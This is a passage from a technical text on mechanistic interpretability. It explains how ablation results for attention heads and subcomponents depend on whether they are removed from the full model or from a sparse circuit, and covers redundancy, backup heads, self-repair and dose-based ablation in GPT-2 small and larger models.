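After choosing a replacement value, researchers still have to decide whether to remove a component, such as a head, from the intact model or from a sparse circuit running without the rest of the model. The two experiments can lead to opposite conclusions about the same head.

### Defining the background

The background is the set of other components that keep running during an ablation. Let S be everything that is running before the removal, including the component c. Let out(S, x) be the output on input x when every component outside S has its replacement value. The effect of c on x, given S, is

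effect(c, x | S) = D( out(S, x), out(S∖c, x) )

Here S∖c means S without c, and D is a distance measure, such as KL divergence or the change in logit difference. This quantity is the full-model effect when S is the full model M, and the in-circuit effect when S is the circuit C.

The full model and the sparse circuit are only two of the possible backgrounds for an ablation. When researchers remove one head or MLP layer from GPT-2 small, each of the other 155 may be on or off, which gives 2¹⁵⁵, or about 5 × 10⁴⁶, possible backgrounds. Researchers can't remove a component that is already outside the circuit, so it has no in-circuit effect, but they can add it to the circuit and measure the change. The same formula gives this change, with S equal to C plus c.

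*Conditional Co-Ablation* measures how far the logits move when a head is removed from the intact model, and how far they move when it is removed after a chosen set of other heads. The paper proves that the difference between the two shifts is exactly the sum of all the interactions between the head and that set. For two components, the interaction is the effect of removing both minus the effects of removing each alone. If removing either a or b alone has no effect and removing both has an effect of 1, the interaction is 1, and the effect of removing a rises from 0 to 1 once b is gone.

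When the set has three heads, a candidate head has seven such interactions. Measuring its effect in two backgrounds gives only their total. Positive and negative interactions may cancel in that total, so equal effects in two backgrounds do not prove that a component works independently of the others.

### Saved values and recomputed values

When a circuit runs alone, each remaining component computes its output from whatever else is still running. Activation patching often pastes in a value saved from another run instead. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching. *Noising* runs the model on a normal prompt and inserts values from a corrupted one, to see what breaks the behaviour. *Denoising* runs the corrupted prompt and inserts values from the normal one, to see what restores it.

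The saved value used to denoise a component comes from a run in which everything before that component was working, so denoising does not test the component with everything else switched off, though it can look that way. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are all necessary, while denoising shows that the neuron alone is sufficient.

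The neuron is sufficient only because its saved output contains the result of the earlier steps. It would not respond if it had to compute its output from the corrupted prompt. A circuit made of that neuron alone would therefore pass a denoising test but fail a test in which it had to run by itself.

### Which output to compare with

The formula above measures how much the circuit depends on c by comparing the circuit's output with and without c. Researchers can also compute D(out(M, x), out(C∖c, x)), which compares the output of the circuit without c to the full model's output. This measures how well the circuit still matches the model after c is removed, and it includes any mismatch that existed before the removal.

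Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 for the full model, 3.3 for the circuit, and 3.0 for the circuit without c. Removing c lowers the circuit's logit difference by 0.3 and leaves it 1.0 below the model's. The circuit was already 0.7 below the model before the removal, so after subtracting that gap, both comparisons give 0.3.

The two measures disagree when a circuit outperforms the model. Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of 0.55, the circuit gives it 0.99, and removing c lowers the circuit's probability to 0.55. If all other tokens are treated as one, the KL divergence between the circuit's outputs before and after the removal is 0.54 nats, a large effect. But the circuit's divergence from the full model's output falls from 1.39 nats to 0, so by that measure removing c improves the circuit.

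*Conditional Co-Ablation* compares each reduced model with its own output, but it weights the changes in the logits by the intact model's probabilities in both backgrounds, so a difference between the two effects can't come from a change in the weighting.

### Three toy models

Three small formulas show how the effect of removing a part can depend on the background. In each one, y is the output, removing a part sets it to 0, and the effect of a is the absolute change in y when a is removed.

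| Model | What is running | y | y without a | Effect of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate: y = min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1 | Full model | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | Circuit with a only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| | Circuit with a and b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Product: y = a · b, with a = b = 1 | Full model | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| | Circuit with a and b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suppressor: y = b + max(0, a − s), with a = s = 1 and b = 3 | Full model | 3 | 3 | 0 |
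| | Circuit with a and b | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The duplicate model is a numerical version of the OR case, in which either input is enough. A circuit that keeps only *a* is perfectly faithful but fails completely when *a* is removed.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* proves that the smallest set of connections with the best possible faithfulness contains every input to an AND gate and every input to a sum, but only one input to each OR gate. A search that favors small circuits therefore tends to discard the duplicate inputs, which makes the remaining one look indispensable.

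If the circuit keeps both a and b, removing either one alone has no effect in the full model or in the circuit, so the redundancy again goes undetected.

Duplication in real models is usually partial. With a = b = 0.7, the full model still outputs 1, and removing a lowers this to 0.7, an effect of 0.3. A circuit with only a outputs 0.7, and removing a lowers this to 0, an effect of 0.7. The effect still differs between the full model and the circuit, but by much less, and the circuit is no longer perfectly faithful.

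In the product model, removing a part from the full model gives the same answer as removing it from the sparse circuit, but only because a faithful circuit has to include both inputs. If a circuit kept a but set b to 0, the output would be 0 with or without a, so a would seem to do nothing even though it is essential. If b were replaced with a mean of 0.5, the effect of a would be 0.5. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) repeats the general rule that noising can recover a whole AND gate but not a whole OR gate, and denoising does the reverse.

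In the suppressor model, removing a has an effect of 0 in the full model and 1 in the circuit, the same as in the duplicate model, although nothing duplicates a. In the full model, s cancels a before it reaches the output. The circuit leaves out s, so a reaches the output and raises y to 4. Anyone looking only at the two effects could easily mistake this for redundancy.

The outputs themselves tell the two cases apart. Let m be the measured performance, and count effects as drops in m, so that they can be negative. Then rearranging the definitions gives

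full-model effect − in-circuit effect = [m(M) − m(C)] − [m(M∖c) − m(C∖c)]

The left bracket is the mismatch between model and circuit before the removal, and the right bracket is the mismatch after it. In the duplicate model these are 0 and 1, so the circuit matches until a is removed. In the suppressor model they are −1 and 0, so the circuit overshoots at first and matches only after a is removed. Reporting all four outputs, not just the two effects, would distinguish the two cases.

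The completeness test that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022 measures the right bracket when the removed set is a single component. A perfectly faithful circuit fails that test if removing one of its components has a different effect in the circuit than in the full model.

### Four combinations of effects

Once researchers have chosen cut-offs for "small" and "large", each component of the circuit falls into one of four groups, and each group has more than one possible explanation. A later section covers the problem of choosing the cut-offs.

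| Full-model effect | In-circuit effect | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | Both the model and the circuit depend on c for this task. Or c gives general support, such as a steady contribution that sets the size of activations. |
| Small | Large | The circuit omits a duplicate of c. Later components make up for the loss of c in the full model (self-repair). The circuit omits a suppressor. Replacement values elsewhere have made the circuit fragile. |
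| Large | Small | c acts through components that the circuit omits. c holds back something that the circuit omits. The circuit lacks a partner that c works with. The measure is near its limit and cannot register the change. |
| Small | Small | c does nothing relevant on these inputs. The circuit contains both c and its duplicate. The chosen measure does not pick up what c does. |

If removing a component has a small effect in the full model but a large effect in the sparse circuit, the component may be redundant. The pattern doesn't prove redundancy, because the suppressor model also produces it.

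The opposite pattern, where removing a part has a large effect in the full model and a small one in the circuit, can occur even when the circuit's output is exactly right. For example, let y = b − max(0, s − a), with b = 3 and a = s = 1, where removing a part sets it to zero. The full model outputs 3, but removing a lowers this to 2 because a no longer cancels s. A circuit containing only a and b outputs 3 with or without a, since s is already absent. A minimality check inside the circuit would therefore discard a, although the full model relies on it.

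Small effects in both the full model and the circuit are the hardest to interpret. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that some backups look exactly like irrelevant components in the intact model. In its example, only one of two components becomes important when a third is missing, but both have the same activations, output derivatives and zero effect when ablated alone, so no score based on those measurements can tell them apart. Testing inside a circuit helps only if the circuit leaves out the component that the backup stands in for. Otherwise, the backup stays idle, as it does in the full model.

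### What each background can validate

If removing c from the full model has a large effect, that is evidence that the model's output depends on c when the rest of the model is available. This evidence is relevant to claims about the model's normal behaviour, but it does not show that c belongs to any particular circuit. The model may still use c if the effect is small.

A large in-circuit effect shows that the circuit would do worse, or at least behave differently, without part c, which supports the claim that the circuit is minimal. The 2022 minimality test measures an in-circuit effect after removing some further set K from the circuit. An in-circuit effect cannot show that c has the same role in the full model.

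A circuit may match the model's output but compute it differently. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that agreement on one input is very weak evidence that the two run similar algorithms. Different functions can have the same value at one point. The paper also argues that adding connections to a circuit during a search can worsen the match on one input even as the function as a whole gets closer to the model's. An in-circuit effect measured on one prompt may therefore reflect a function that the model does not compute.

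Researchers can also treat the whole circuit as a single component and the rest of the model as its environment. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post about a small toy network, does this with four scores:

- *Sufficiency*: in a corrupted run, the test restores the circuit's clean values and checks whether the behaviour returns.
- *Necessity*: in a clean run, it corrupts the circuit and checks whether the behaviour disappears.
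- *Completeness*: in a corrupted run, it restores the environment's clean values. If the behaviour returns, the circuit has missed something.
- *Independence*: in a clean run, it corrupts the environment. If the behaviour disappears, the circuit depends on something outside itself.

Several candidate circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but only one scored highest for completeness and independence. This is a little surprising, because necessity and completeness both combine a corrupted circuit with a clean environment. The scores probably differ because patching holds one of the two at saved values while the other is recomputed, as in the "Nobel Peace" example. The scores could not distinguish between versions of the top circuit that had the same components but different connections. These results come from only four inputs to a toy network.

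### Closing a bracket

Removing parts of the circuit that Bushnaq and colleagues found for closing the bracket in "< u , v" can have different effects in the full model and in the sparse circuit. The circuit has 158 subcomponents, five of which belong to layer 1's attention output matrix at the position of "v". Information about the opening "<" can reach that position only through attention.

Bushnaq and colleagues removed the layer 1 attention output subcomponents from the full model, and from the circuit under two kinds of mask. *Plain masks* multiply each subcomponent by its causal importance, so everything outside the circuit is completely off. *Worst-case masks* come from a search (described in a later section) for the most damaging values that the causal importances allow, so subcomponents outside the circuit may be partly or fully on.

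| Background | Probability of ">" before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.547 | 0.015 |
| Circuit, worst-case masks | Not reported | 0.021 |
| Circuit, plain masks | About 1.000 | About 1.000 |

In the full model, the removal severely disrupts the model's prediction, and the most likely next token becomes the end-of-text token, with a probability of 0.056. Under plain masks, the same removal seems to make no difference. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that plain masks can be very misleading about causes, and that worst-case masks help avoid underestimating how many subcomponents the model uses.

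Because the starting value under worst-case masks is missing, the effect within the circuit can only be estimated. A fall to 0.021 would mean little if the circuit had started at 0.03, but such a low start is unlikely because the procedure that selected the circuit penalised low probabilities under those masks. Two pronoun circuits that Bushnaq and colleagues built with the same method assigned probabilities of 0.443 to "her" and 0.383 to "his" under worst-case masks, compared with 1.000 under plain masks. From a similar start, the bracket circuit would have lost about 3 nats of log-probability, not far from the 3.6 nats lost by the full model.

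Layer 1 may seem not to matter under plain masks because they switch off many subcomponents that favour other tokens, so a weaker signal for ">" is enough. In the full model, those subcomponents are active, and the signal from layer 1 may help ">" outscore the other tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues give a similar explanation for a much smaller pronoun circuit, which produces the right word when run alone but does not suppress pathways that favour other words.

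Another explanation is that the measure has reached its limit. The size of the interaction between two MLP subcomponents in the same circuit depends on the scale used. Removing one from the full model lowers the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.158, removing the other lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. In log-probability, the separate losses add up to 2.05 nats, but the joint loss is 2.48, so each subcomponent appears to matter more when the other is missing. In log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), the interaction almost disappears, because the separate losses add up to 3.19 and the joint loss is 3.22.

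A probability can stay at "about 1.000" even when its log-odds fall substantially. Removing the layer 1 subcomponents from the full model lowers the log-odds of ">" by 4.4. If the circuit's probability under plain masks were 0.999999, the same fall in log-odds would lower it to 0.99992, which still rounds to 1.000. Layer 1 might therefore affect the log-odds as much in the circuit as in the full model, and publishing the logits would settle whether it does.

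Both explanations, competition and saturation, support the warning about plain masks. If a search scores circuits by log-probability under those masks, discarding the layer 1 subcomponents barely lowers the score.

Removing layer 2's attention output subcomponents from the full model lowers the probability of ">" to 0.02, almost as far as removing layer 1's does, but the damage is different. The probability of ")" rises from 0.079 to 0.279 and that of "]" from 0.015 to 0.075, so the model still predicts a closing bracket but no longer identifies the correct type. Measuring only the probability of ">" would miss this difference.

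### Everything on and everything off

In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, William Mayner tested groups of subcomponents from the same model, both with everything else on and with everything else off. He kept the decomposition fixed and compared several methods of clustering, the step that groups subcomponents that seem to belong to the same mechanism. *Coactivation* groups subcomponents whose causal importances tend to be high together. *Tangent-field* and *full K-FAC* rely on gradients, which describe how the model would respond to small changes.

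Mayner selected clusters for a behaviour and measured two things. Let p be the probability of the correct next token:

necessity = ln p(all on) − ln p(all on except the selected clusters)

recovery = [ln p(selected clusters only) − ln p(all off)] / [ln p(all on) − ln p(all off)]

Recovery is the faithfulness score calculated using log-probability. Necessity is a loss in nats and has no fixed upper limit. The results for three prompts, all from one of four runs, were as follows.

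| Prompt → next token | Coactivation: necessity / recovery | Tangent-field: necessity / recovery | Full K-FAC: necessity / recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The prose insertion is (the internal identifier" → ")" | 18.26 / 0.994 | 4.67 / 0.883 | 5.69 / 0.916 |
| "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to" → "her" | 14.24 / 0.999 | 1.66 / −0.002 | 1.78 / 0.001 |
| "The prose insertion is [a deterministic ordering" → "]" | 9.33 / 0.998 | 2.97 / 0.804 | 2.21 / 0.850 |

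On the first prompt, with everything else off, the coactivation and tangent-field clusters recover similar shares of the gap, 0.994 and 0.883. But removing the coactivation clusters from the full model divides the probability of ")" by about 85 million, while removing the tangent-field clusters divides it by only about 107. Removing the tangent-field clusters may have a smaller effect because other subcomponents can perform part of the same function.

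The necessity of 18.26, however, is too large to reflect only lost knowledge of the answer. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would give each one a probability of 0.00002, so losing all knowledge of the answer could lower the right token's log-probability by at most about 10.8 nats. A larger drop means that the rest of the model suppresses the right token, or that the removal has disrupted the model more generally.

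Mayner's third measure, the disruption of unrelated text, indicates general damage. In the tests on closing brackets and similar marks, tangent-field clusters scored 7.38 nats lower than coactivation clusters on necessity but disrupted unrelated text by 6.18 nats less. The coactivation clusters may therefore include subcomponents that the model uses for almost everything, so their higher necessity score alone does not show that they are specific to brackets. Mayner still favoured coactivation because it scored higher on both necessity and recovery when the results for the two behaviours were pooled.

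The pronoun prompt shows the reverse problem. The tangent-field clusters recover nothing when everything else is off, so a researcher who ran only that test would have dismissed them. But removing them from the full model makes "her" about five times less likely. The product model would predict both results for a selection that contains only one of two essential parts.

The background can change which method looks better. On the square-bracket prompt, tangent-field scores higher than full K-FAC on necessity (2.97 versus 2.21) but lower on recovery (0.804 versus 0.850).

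## Redundancy, backup parts and self-repair

If researchers remove a head from a language model and the output barely changes, the head may still matter. Another component may perform the same function, may take over after the removal, or may have been counteracting the head until then. Researchers need extra measurements to tell these cases apart, and two papers from 2026 disagree about which one explains the best-known examples.

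### Four reasons for a small full-model effect

Call the removed component A, and suppose that at most one other component, B, is involved.

B is an *active duplicate* of A if it does the same work at the same time and either one alone is enough, as in the earlier toy case min(1, a + b).

In a *dormant backup*, B contributes little while A is running. When A is ablated, B's output changes and partly replaces A's contribution.

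An *opposing part* B reads A's output and contributes in the opposite direction, so removing A also removes B's opposition to it. Let the output be y = 2 + a + b, with a = 1 and b = −0.8a. Removing A lowers the output only from 2.2 to 2.0, although A adds 1. No other part has replaced A's contribution, and B follows the same rule before and after the removal.

*Idle part.* A does nothing for this task.

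| Why A's effect is small | Remove B alone | Remove A after B | B's output once A is gone | Remove A but freeze B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is an active duplicate | No change | Large loss | Unchanged | No further loss |
| B is a dormant backup | No change | Large loss | Helps more | Further loss |
| B opposes A | Performance improves | Large loss | Opposes less | Further loss |
| A is idle | Depends on B | No loss | Unchanged | No further loss |

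Freezing B means holding it at the output it had in the intact model, so it cannot respond to the removal of A. In the opposing example, freezing B at −0.8 while removing A gives 1.2, which is 0.8 lower than when B can respond. Freezing a backup would cause a similar drop. The freezing test therefore shows that B's response restores performance, but not whether B started helping or stopped opposing. Removing B alone separates those two cases, because performance improves only if B was opposing A.

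Switching parts on and off cannot distinguish a duplicate from a backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* illustrates a backup with the formula y = q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 if the main component is present and 0 if it is missing. When q and b are each 0 or 1, this gives the same four outputs as min(1, q + b), which describes a duplicate. Researchers have to look inside the model to see whether the second component changes when the main one is removed.

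Idleness is the hardest of the four to establish, because A may matter only in the absence of a component that nobody has thought to remove.

### How researchers found self-repair

Self-repair is a change in later components after an ablation that restores part of the lost behaviour. Wang and colleagues described it in GPT-2 small in 2022. When they removed the name movers, the backup name movers partly compensated for the loss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures the effect on its own set of prompts, where the intact model's logit difference is 2.57. Removing the three main name movers lowers the difference by 0.28, removing the eight backups lowers it by 0.30, and removing all eleven heads lowers it by 1.30.

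Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) summarise later studies of self-repair in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues reported that whole layers of the model Chinchilla 7B compensate for one another, and called this the Hydra effect. In 2024 Rushing and Nanda published the most systematic study so far, and concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

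Rushing and Nanda attributed part of self-repair to normalisation, the rescaling of the residual stream before each component reads it. If removing a head makes the stream 10% smaller, normalisation makes everything left in it about 11% larger, including whatever still favours the right answer. The output then partly recovers even if no other component changes its behaviour. They attributed another part to a few late MLP neurons that counteract an earlier head's output, and do so less when that head is removed.

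Normalisation seems to have only a small effect in the two recent studies. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* fixed the normalisation scaling at its values from the intact model, the backup heads kept about 80% of the increase in their effects. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the changes they checked.

The opposing neurons matter more to the current debate. Wang and colleagues had also noticed that the negative name movers weaken when the name movers are removed. Their circuit therefore showed signs of both backup parts becoming more active and opposing parts weakening.

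### Conditional co-ablation

The tests in the table require researchers to know which component is B. *Conditional Co-Ablation*, published in July 2026, is a method for finding it. For the indirect-object task, it works as follows:

1. Choose a primary set, the components whose backups you want to find. Here it is the three main name movers.
2. Run the intact model and save its logits.
3. Ablate each of the other 141 heads on its own, and save how much the logits change.
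4. Remove the whole primary set and save the new logits.
5. With the primary set still missing, ablate each of the 141 heads again, and save how much the logits change from those in step 4.
6. Calculate the size of every change. For each head, subtract the size from step 3 from the size from step 5, then rank the heads by the result.

The size of a change is

E(v) = Σ p(token) × (v(token) − v̄)²

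Here v is the change in each token's logit, p is the token's probability in the intact model, and v̄ is the average of v weighted by p. If every logit changes by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same and E is 0. For small changes, E is about twice the KL divergence.

The subtraction in step 6 removes the importance a head already had. A head with a size of 0.50 in both steps scores 0, however much the model depends on it, while a head that goes from 0.01 to 0.09 scores 0.08. A purely opposing part gets a negative score because its effect shrinks when the part it opposes is removed. In the example above, removing B changes the output by 0.8 while A is present, but by nothing once A is gone. The method is therefore a test for backups, and will miss self-repair that comes from this loss of opposition.

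The main test was whether the eight documented backup heads in GPT-2 small ranked above the other heads. As before, a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These results use zero ablation.

| Basis of the ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the intact model | 0.60 |
| Best gradient estimate in the intact model | 0.67 |
| Effect with the primary set removed | 0.76 |
| Growth in effect, by subtraction (the standard method) | 0.94 |
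| Growth in effect, by division | 0.98 |
| Change in direct contribution to the right name | 0.97 |
| Similarity in activity to the name movers in the intact model | 0.93 |

Comparing the intact and reduced models clearly helps. Taking the difference between them also improves gradient estimates, from 0.67 to 0.94. The ranking depends on removing the name movers specifically. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the study picked the 16 most like the name movers in the damage they caused, their effect on the output and their depth in the model. Removing these sets instead gave an average score of only 0.40.

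The last row of the table is surprising because its ranking requires no ablation. The paper proves that a dormant backup can look the same as an idle part when each component is measured on its own. The proof doesn't cover measurements that relate a component to the name movers, and these can still detect a dormant backup.

Even with a high score, only four of the top eight heads are documented backups. The division version averages 5.75 of the eight, but the paper prefers subtraction because division is unstable when the intact effect is close to zero.

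### Does adding the backups complete the circuit?

*Conditional Co-Ablation* then tested whether the heads it found fill a gap in the circuit. It removed the name movers from both the full model and the circuit, and measured how much the logit difference fell in each. Incompleteness is the absolute difference between the two falls. It is 0 if the circuit responds to the removal as the model does.

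The circuit without backups had an incompleteness score of 0.47. Adding the method's top eight heads lowered the score to 0.24, whereas adding eight random heads gave 0.50. The published circuit, which includes the documented backups, scored 0.30. These results support the method, but adding the top eight heads from a simpler ranking lowered the score further, to 0.18. That ranking used the size of each head's effect after the name movers were removed, without subtracting its effect in the intact model.

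The paper argues that the simpler ranking picks heads that matter in general, not the real backups. It tests this by removing each method's selected heads together with the name movers, then comparing the outputs with those produced by removing the documented backups and the name movers. The KL divergence was 0.17 nats for conditional co-ablation and 0.46 for the simpler ranking, so conditional co-ablation was clearly closer on this measure. Its logit difference, however, was still off by an average of 0.99 nats, compared with 1.71 for the simpler ranking and 1.24 for random heads. That is a large error, since removing the name movers and the documented backups lowers the logit difference by only 1.30 in total.

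The freezing test gave another mixed result. With the name movers removed, freezing the eight documented backups reduced performance by a further 0.57 nats, and freezing the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation reduced it by 0.90. But freezing the eight heads with the highest gradient estimates, none of which is a documented backup, reduced it by 1.36. Some of these may be opposing heads, which would also reduce performance when frozen because their opposition stays in place.

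Evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. The study removed four kinds of primary head from GPT-2 small, testing each kind with three forms of prompt, and froze heads one at a time after each removal. Its scores correlated positively with the measured repair in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

It also tested eight other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on repeated text. In each model, the primary set was four induction heads, and the method picked ten more heads to remove with them. In all eight models, removing the heads it picked did more damage than removing random heads. But its average advantage over random heads was 6.7-fold, about the same as the 6.9-fold advantage of a gradient method that uses only the intact model. The large gain in finding backups on the indirect-object task has therefore not clearly carried over to other circuits.

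### Ablation as a dose

In October 2026 Ahmad and colleagues offered a different explanation. They argue that much apparent self-repair comes from counterweights, components that already respond to a signal in the intact model by counteracting it. When an ablation removes the signal, it also removes this counteracting effect.

One study examined how four models of seven to nine billion parameters judge statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in a single attribute. In every model, a "core" of one or two neurons accounted for much of the verdict. Replacing these neurons' values with their values on the partner statement reduced the combined margin in favour of the right verdicts by 53–57%.

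Instead of simply removing the core, they varied its signal along a scale. Let m be the midpoint between a core neuron's values on the two statements, and Δ its value on the partner minus its value on the current statement. Setting the neuron to v then gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at 0 it favours neither verdict, and at −1 it has its partner's value.

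Take an invented neuron that is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so m = 4. On the true statement, Δ = −4, and the usual replacement values give these doses:

| Replacement | v | Dose on the true statement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 |
| Mean of the pair | 4 | 0 |
| Value from the partner | 2 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 |

Zero ablation does much more than remove the signal, because it sets the neuron further towards "false" than its value on the false statement. On the false statement, Δ is +4, so setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of +2 and doubles the signal for the right verdict. Mean ablation can also miss the neutral point. The dose depends on the difference between the neuron's two values, so when they are close together, a small error in m produces a large dose. In the real data, doses from mean ablation reached a magnitude of 5.1.

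### The evidence for counterweights

To see how a later component responds, Ahmad and colleagues set the core to a chosen dose, then gave the later component the value it takes on the partner statement, with the core there at the mirror-image dose. The resulting fall in the margin is the component's contribution, E. It is positive if the component supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. They fitted a straight line to the contributions for doses from −1 to 1:

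E(λ) = own + γλ

γ measures how strongly the component's contribution depends on the core's signal, and "own" is its contribution when that signal is neutral. Components with a negative γ are counterweights, and those with a positive γ are relays, which pass the signal on.

Neuron 13033 in layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B is a clear example. On true statements, it lowers the margin by 2.86 in the intact model, by about 1.8 when the core is neutral (according to the fitted line), and by only 0.50 when the core has its partner's value. The neuron never helps the model reach the right verdict in this range, but because it lowers the margin less, the damage from ablating the core looks smaller.

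Of 81 components after the core, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. This proportion may not hold for other components, because Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose weights make words such as "true" and "wrong" more or less likely.

They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65–91% of the variation at these new doses, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the response is gradual, since a component that switched on at some threshold would stay level and then change abruptly. It is weaker evidence that the response is linear, because a quadratic curve through the same points predicted the new ones with about a sixth of the squared error. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses level off and the line no longer fits.

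### Where the two accounts conflict

Both papers studied the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, so their results can be compared directly. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal from two name movers and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven responded linearly, each with a negative γ. L10.h7 (head 7 in layer 10), a negative name mover, had by far the most negative γ, at −0.89, followed by a backup name mover at −0.13. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the reported backup is the release of an influence that was already active in the intact model.

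However, a component can have a negative γ without opposing the right answer. Suppose own is 0.30 and γ is −0.10. The component contributes 0.20 in the intact model and 0.30 when the core is neutral, so it helps in both cases. If own were 0.10 instead, it would contribute nothing in the intact model and 0.10 when the core is neutral. Ahmad and colleagues would call both components counterweights, but the second also fits the description of a dormant backup, so part of the disagreement is about names.

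Measurements from *Conditional Co-Ablation* suggest that the circuit contains both backups and opponents that relax. They give each group's direct contribution to the logit difference:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight documented backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |

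As a group, the backup heads already contribute positively to the right name in the intact model and contribute more after the removal, so their gain is not mainly a reduction in negative contributions. They account for slightly less than half of the recovery. The rest comes from the other 133 heads, whose combined contribution was negative before the removal. These include the negative name movers, so weaker negative contributions probably explain some of the group's change, but they cannot explain all of it because the group's total becomes positive.

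Both papers also found that the response is gradual. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reduced the name movers' outputs in steps of 25%, and the backups' outputs grew almost evenly, from 1.000 to 1.038, 1.077, 1.114 and 1.150 times their normal size. These are averages, though, and eight heads that switched on at different points could also produce a smooth rise.

The disagreement is over whether any component is inactive in the intact model and starts to act only because of an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues explained their results without such components, but they accept that finding one would contradict their more general conjecture about self-repair. The backup head L10.h6 may be such a component. Its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, but Ahmad and colleagues found no measurable response.

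Differences between the experiments could explain this. *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed three name movers, whereas Ahmad and colleagues varied two and left the third intact. One study measured the head's direct contribution to the output, and the other measured its total effect. When Ahmad and colleagues repeated their analysis with different reference values, all ten heads responded, including L10.h6.

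The dose experiment also doesn't test what happens when a name mover writes nothing. At a dose of 0, a name mover's output is halfway between its outputs on two prompts with the names exchanged, so it should still write about half as much of each name. Zero ablation removes its output entirely, so a backup that responds to missing output would show up under zero ablation but not on the dose scale. To test this, one could gradually turn all three name movers down to zero and measure L10.h6 by itself at each step. A steady rise from the start would favour a standing influence, and a flat stretch followed by a rise would favour a switch.

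### Searching for a backup circuit

Another way to look for redundancy is to delete a whole circuit and search the rest of the model for a replacement. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, July 2026) does this for animacy, the distinction between living agents and things. A model should assign higher probability to words for people, such as "engineer", after "The bridge was inspected by the", and to words for things, such as "storm", after "The bridge was flooded by the".

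Punzo and colleagues studied GPT-2 small and three models of three to four billion parameters. In each model, they ranked the connections between components by estimated importance and kept the smallest set that restored at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of sentence. They then deleted this circuit, ranked the remaining connections again, and tested new circuits of many sizes. The best of these had faithfulness scores between 0.00003 and 0.0004. When they deleted only the 20 most important connections, the best new circuits scored between 0.016 and 0.056.

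These results are strong evidence against a separate route of similar strength. If the effects of two equally strong routes added together, restoring one should recover about half the difference. But Punzo and colleagues point out that there might still be a backup that is spread over a very large set of connections, or that can only be found with a different measure or different sentences.

A backup could also share its early stages with the original circuit. In GPT-2 small, the backup name movers depend on the same earlier heads as the name movers to work out which name occurred twice. Deleting the entire indirect-object circuit would also remove the information the backups need, so a search of the remaining model might find no backup. In the animacy circuits, one of the most important connections runs from the input to the first MLP layer, which any backup might need. Conditional co-ablation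 avoids this problem by removing only the last stage of a circuit.

The replacement values also made it harder to find a backup. The deleted connections still carried values from the sentence with the other verb, which pushed the model towards the wrong kind of noun. On the dose scale, this is closer to −1 than to 0. A weak backup might not have overcome that push.

The search also added little to a simpler test. Punzo and colleagues had already removed the top 20 connections without looking for a replacement, and the models kept between 0.014 and 0.056 of their performance, almost the same range as the best new circuits.

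### Two detectors that partly overlap

Redundancy can be partial. Bushnaq and colleagues found two subcomponents in their small language model that do the same job on some text and different jobs elsewhere. Both belong to the key matrix of layer 1's attention. L1.Attn.k:218 responds to the word "it". L1.Attn.k:485 responds most strongly to "there", but also to "here" and "it".

Both work with the same query subcomponent, L1.Attn.q:308, which responds to verbs such as "is", "was" and "seems" and helps the model attend from them back to an earlier "it" or "there". This lets the model detect phrases such as "it is" and "there is", which tend to be followed by different kinds of text.

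On "it is", both key subcomponents add to the attention score, though k:218 usually adds more. On "there is", the contribution comes from k:485. Only k:218 responds to some other uses of "it", as in "make it probable". The information the model then moves forward overlaps in the same way. Four value subcomponents tend to be active with either key subcomponent, while another, which responds to "there", "where" and "here", is associated only with k:485.

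This evidence comes from when the subcomponents are active and how strongly they interact. Bushnaq and colleagues did not report removing the two together, so the overlap in function has not yet had a causal test. An invented example shows what such a test might find. Suppose k:218 adds 3 to the attention score for "it", k:485 adds 2, and a single competing word has a score of 0. The attention on "it" would then be:

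| Key subcomponents present | Score for "it" | Attention on "it" |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 99% |
| Only k:218 | 3 | 95% |
| Only k:485 | 2 | 88% |
| Neither | 0 | 50% |

Removing either k:218 or k:485 would make only a modest difference on "it is", but removing both would cut attention to "it" by half. On "there is", removing k:485 alone could have a large effect, because k:218 does not respond to "there". k:485 could therefore look redundant in a test on "it is" but essential in a test on "there is".

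## Which inputs to average over

Removing a component changes a model's predictions more at some tokens than at others, but researchers usually report one average. That average depends on which tokens they include, as with L1.Attn.k:485 on "it is" and "there is".

### Rare components and diluted averages

Suppose a component is active on 1 token in 1,000. Removing it costs 2 nats on that token and 0.001 nats on each of the others. The average over all tokens is

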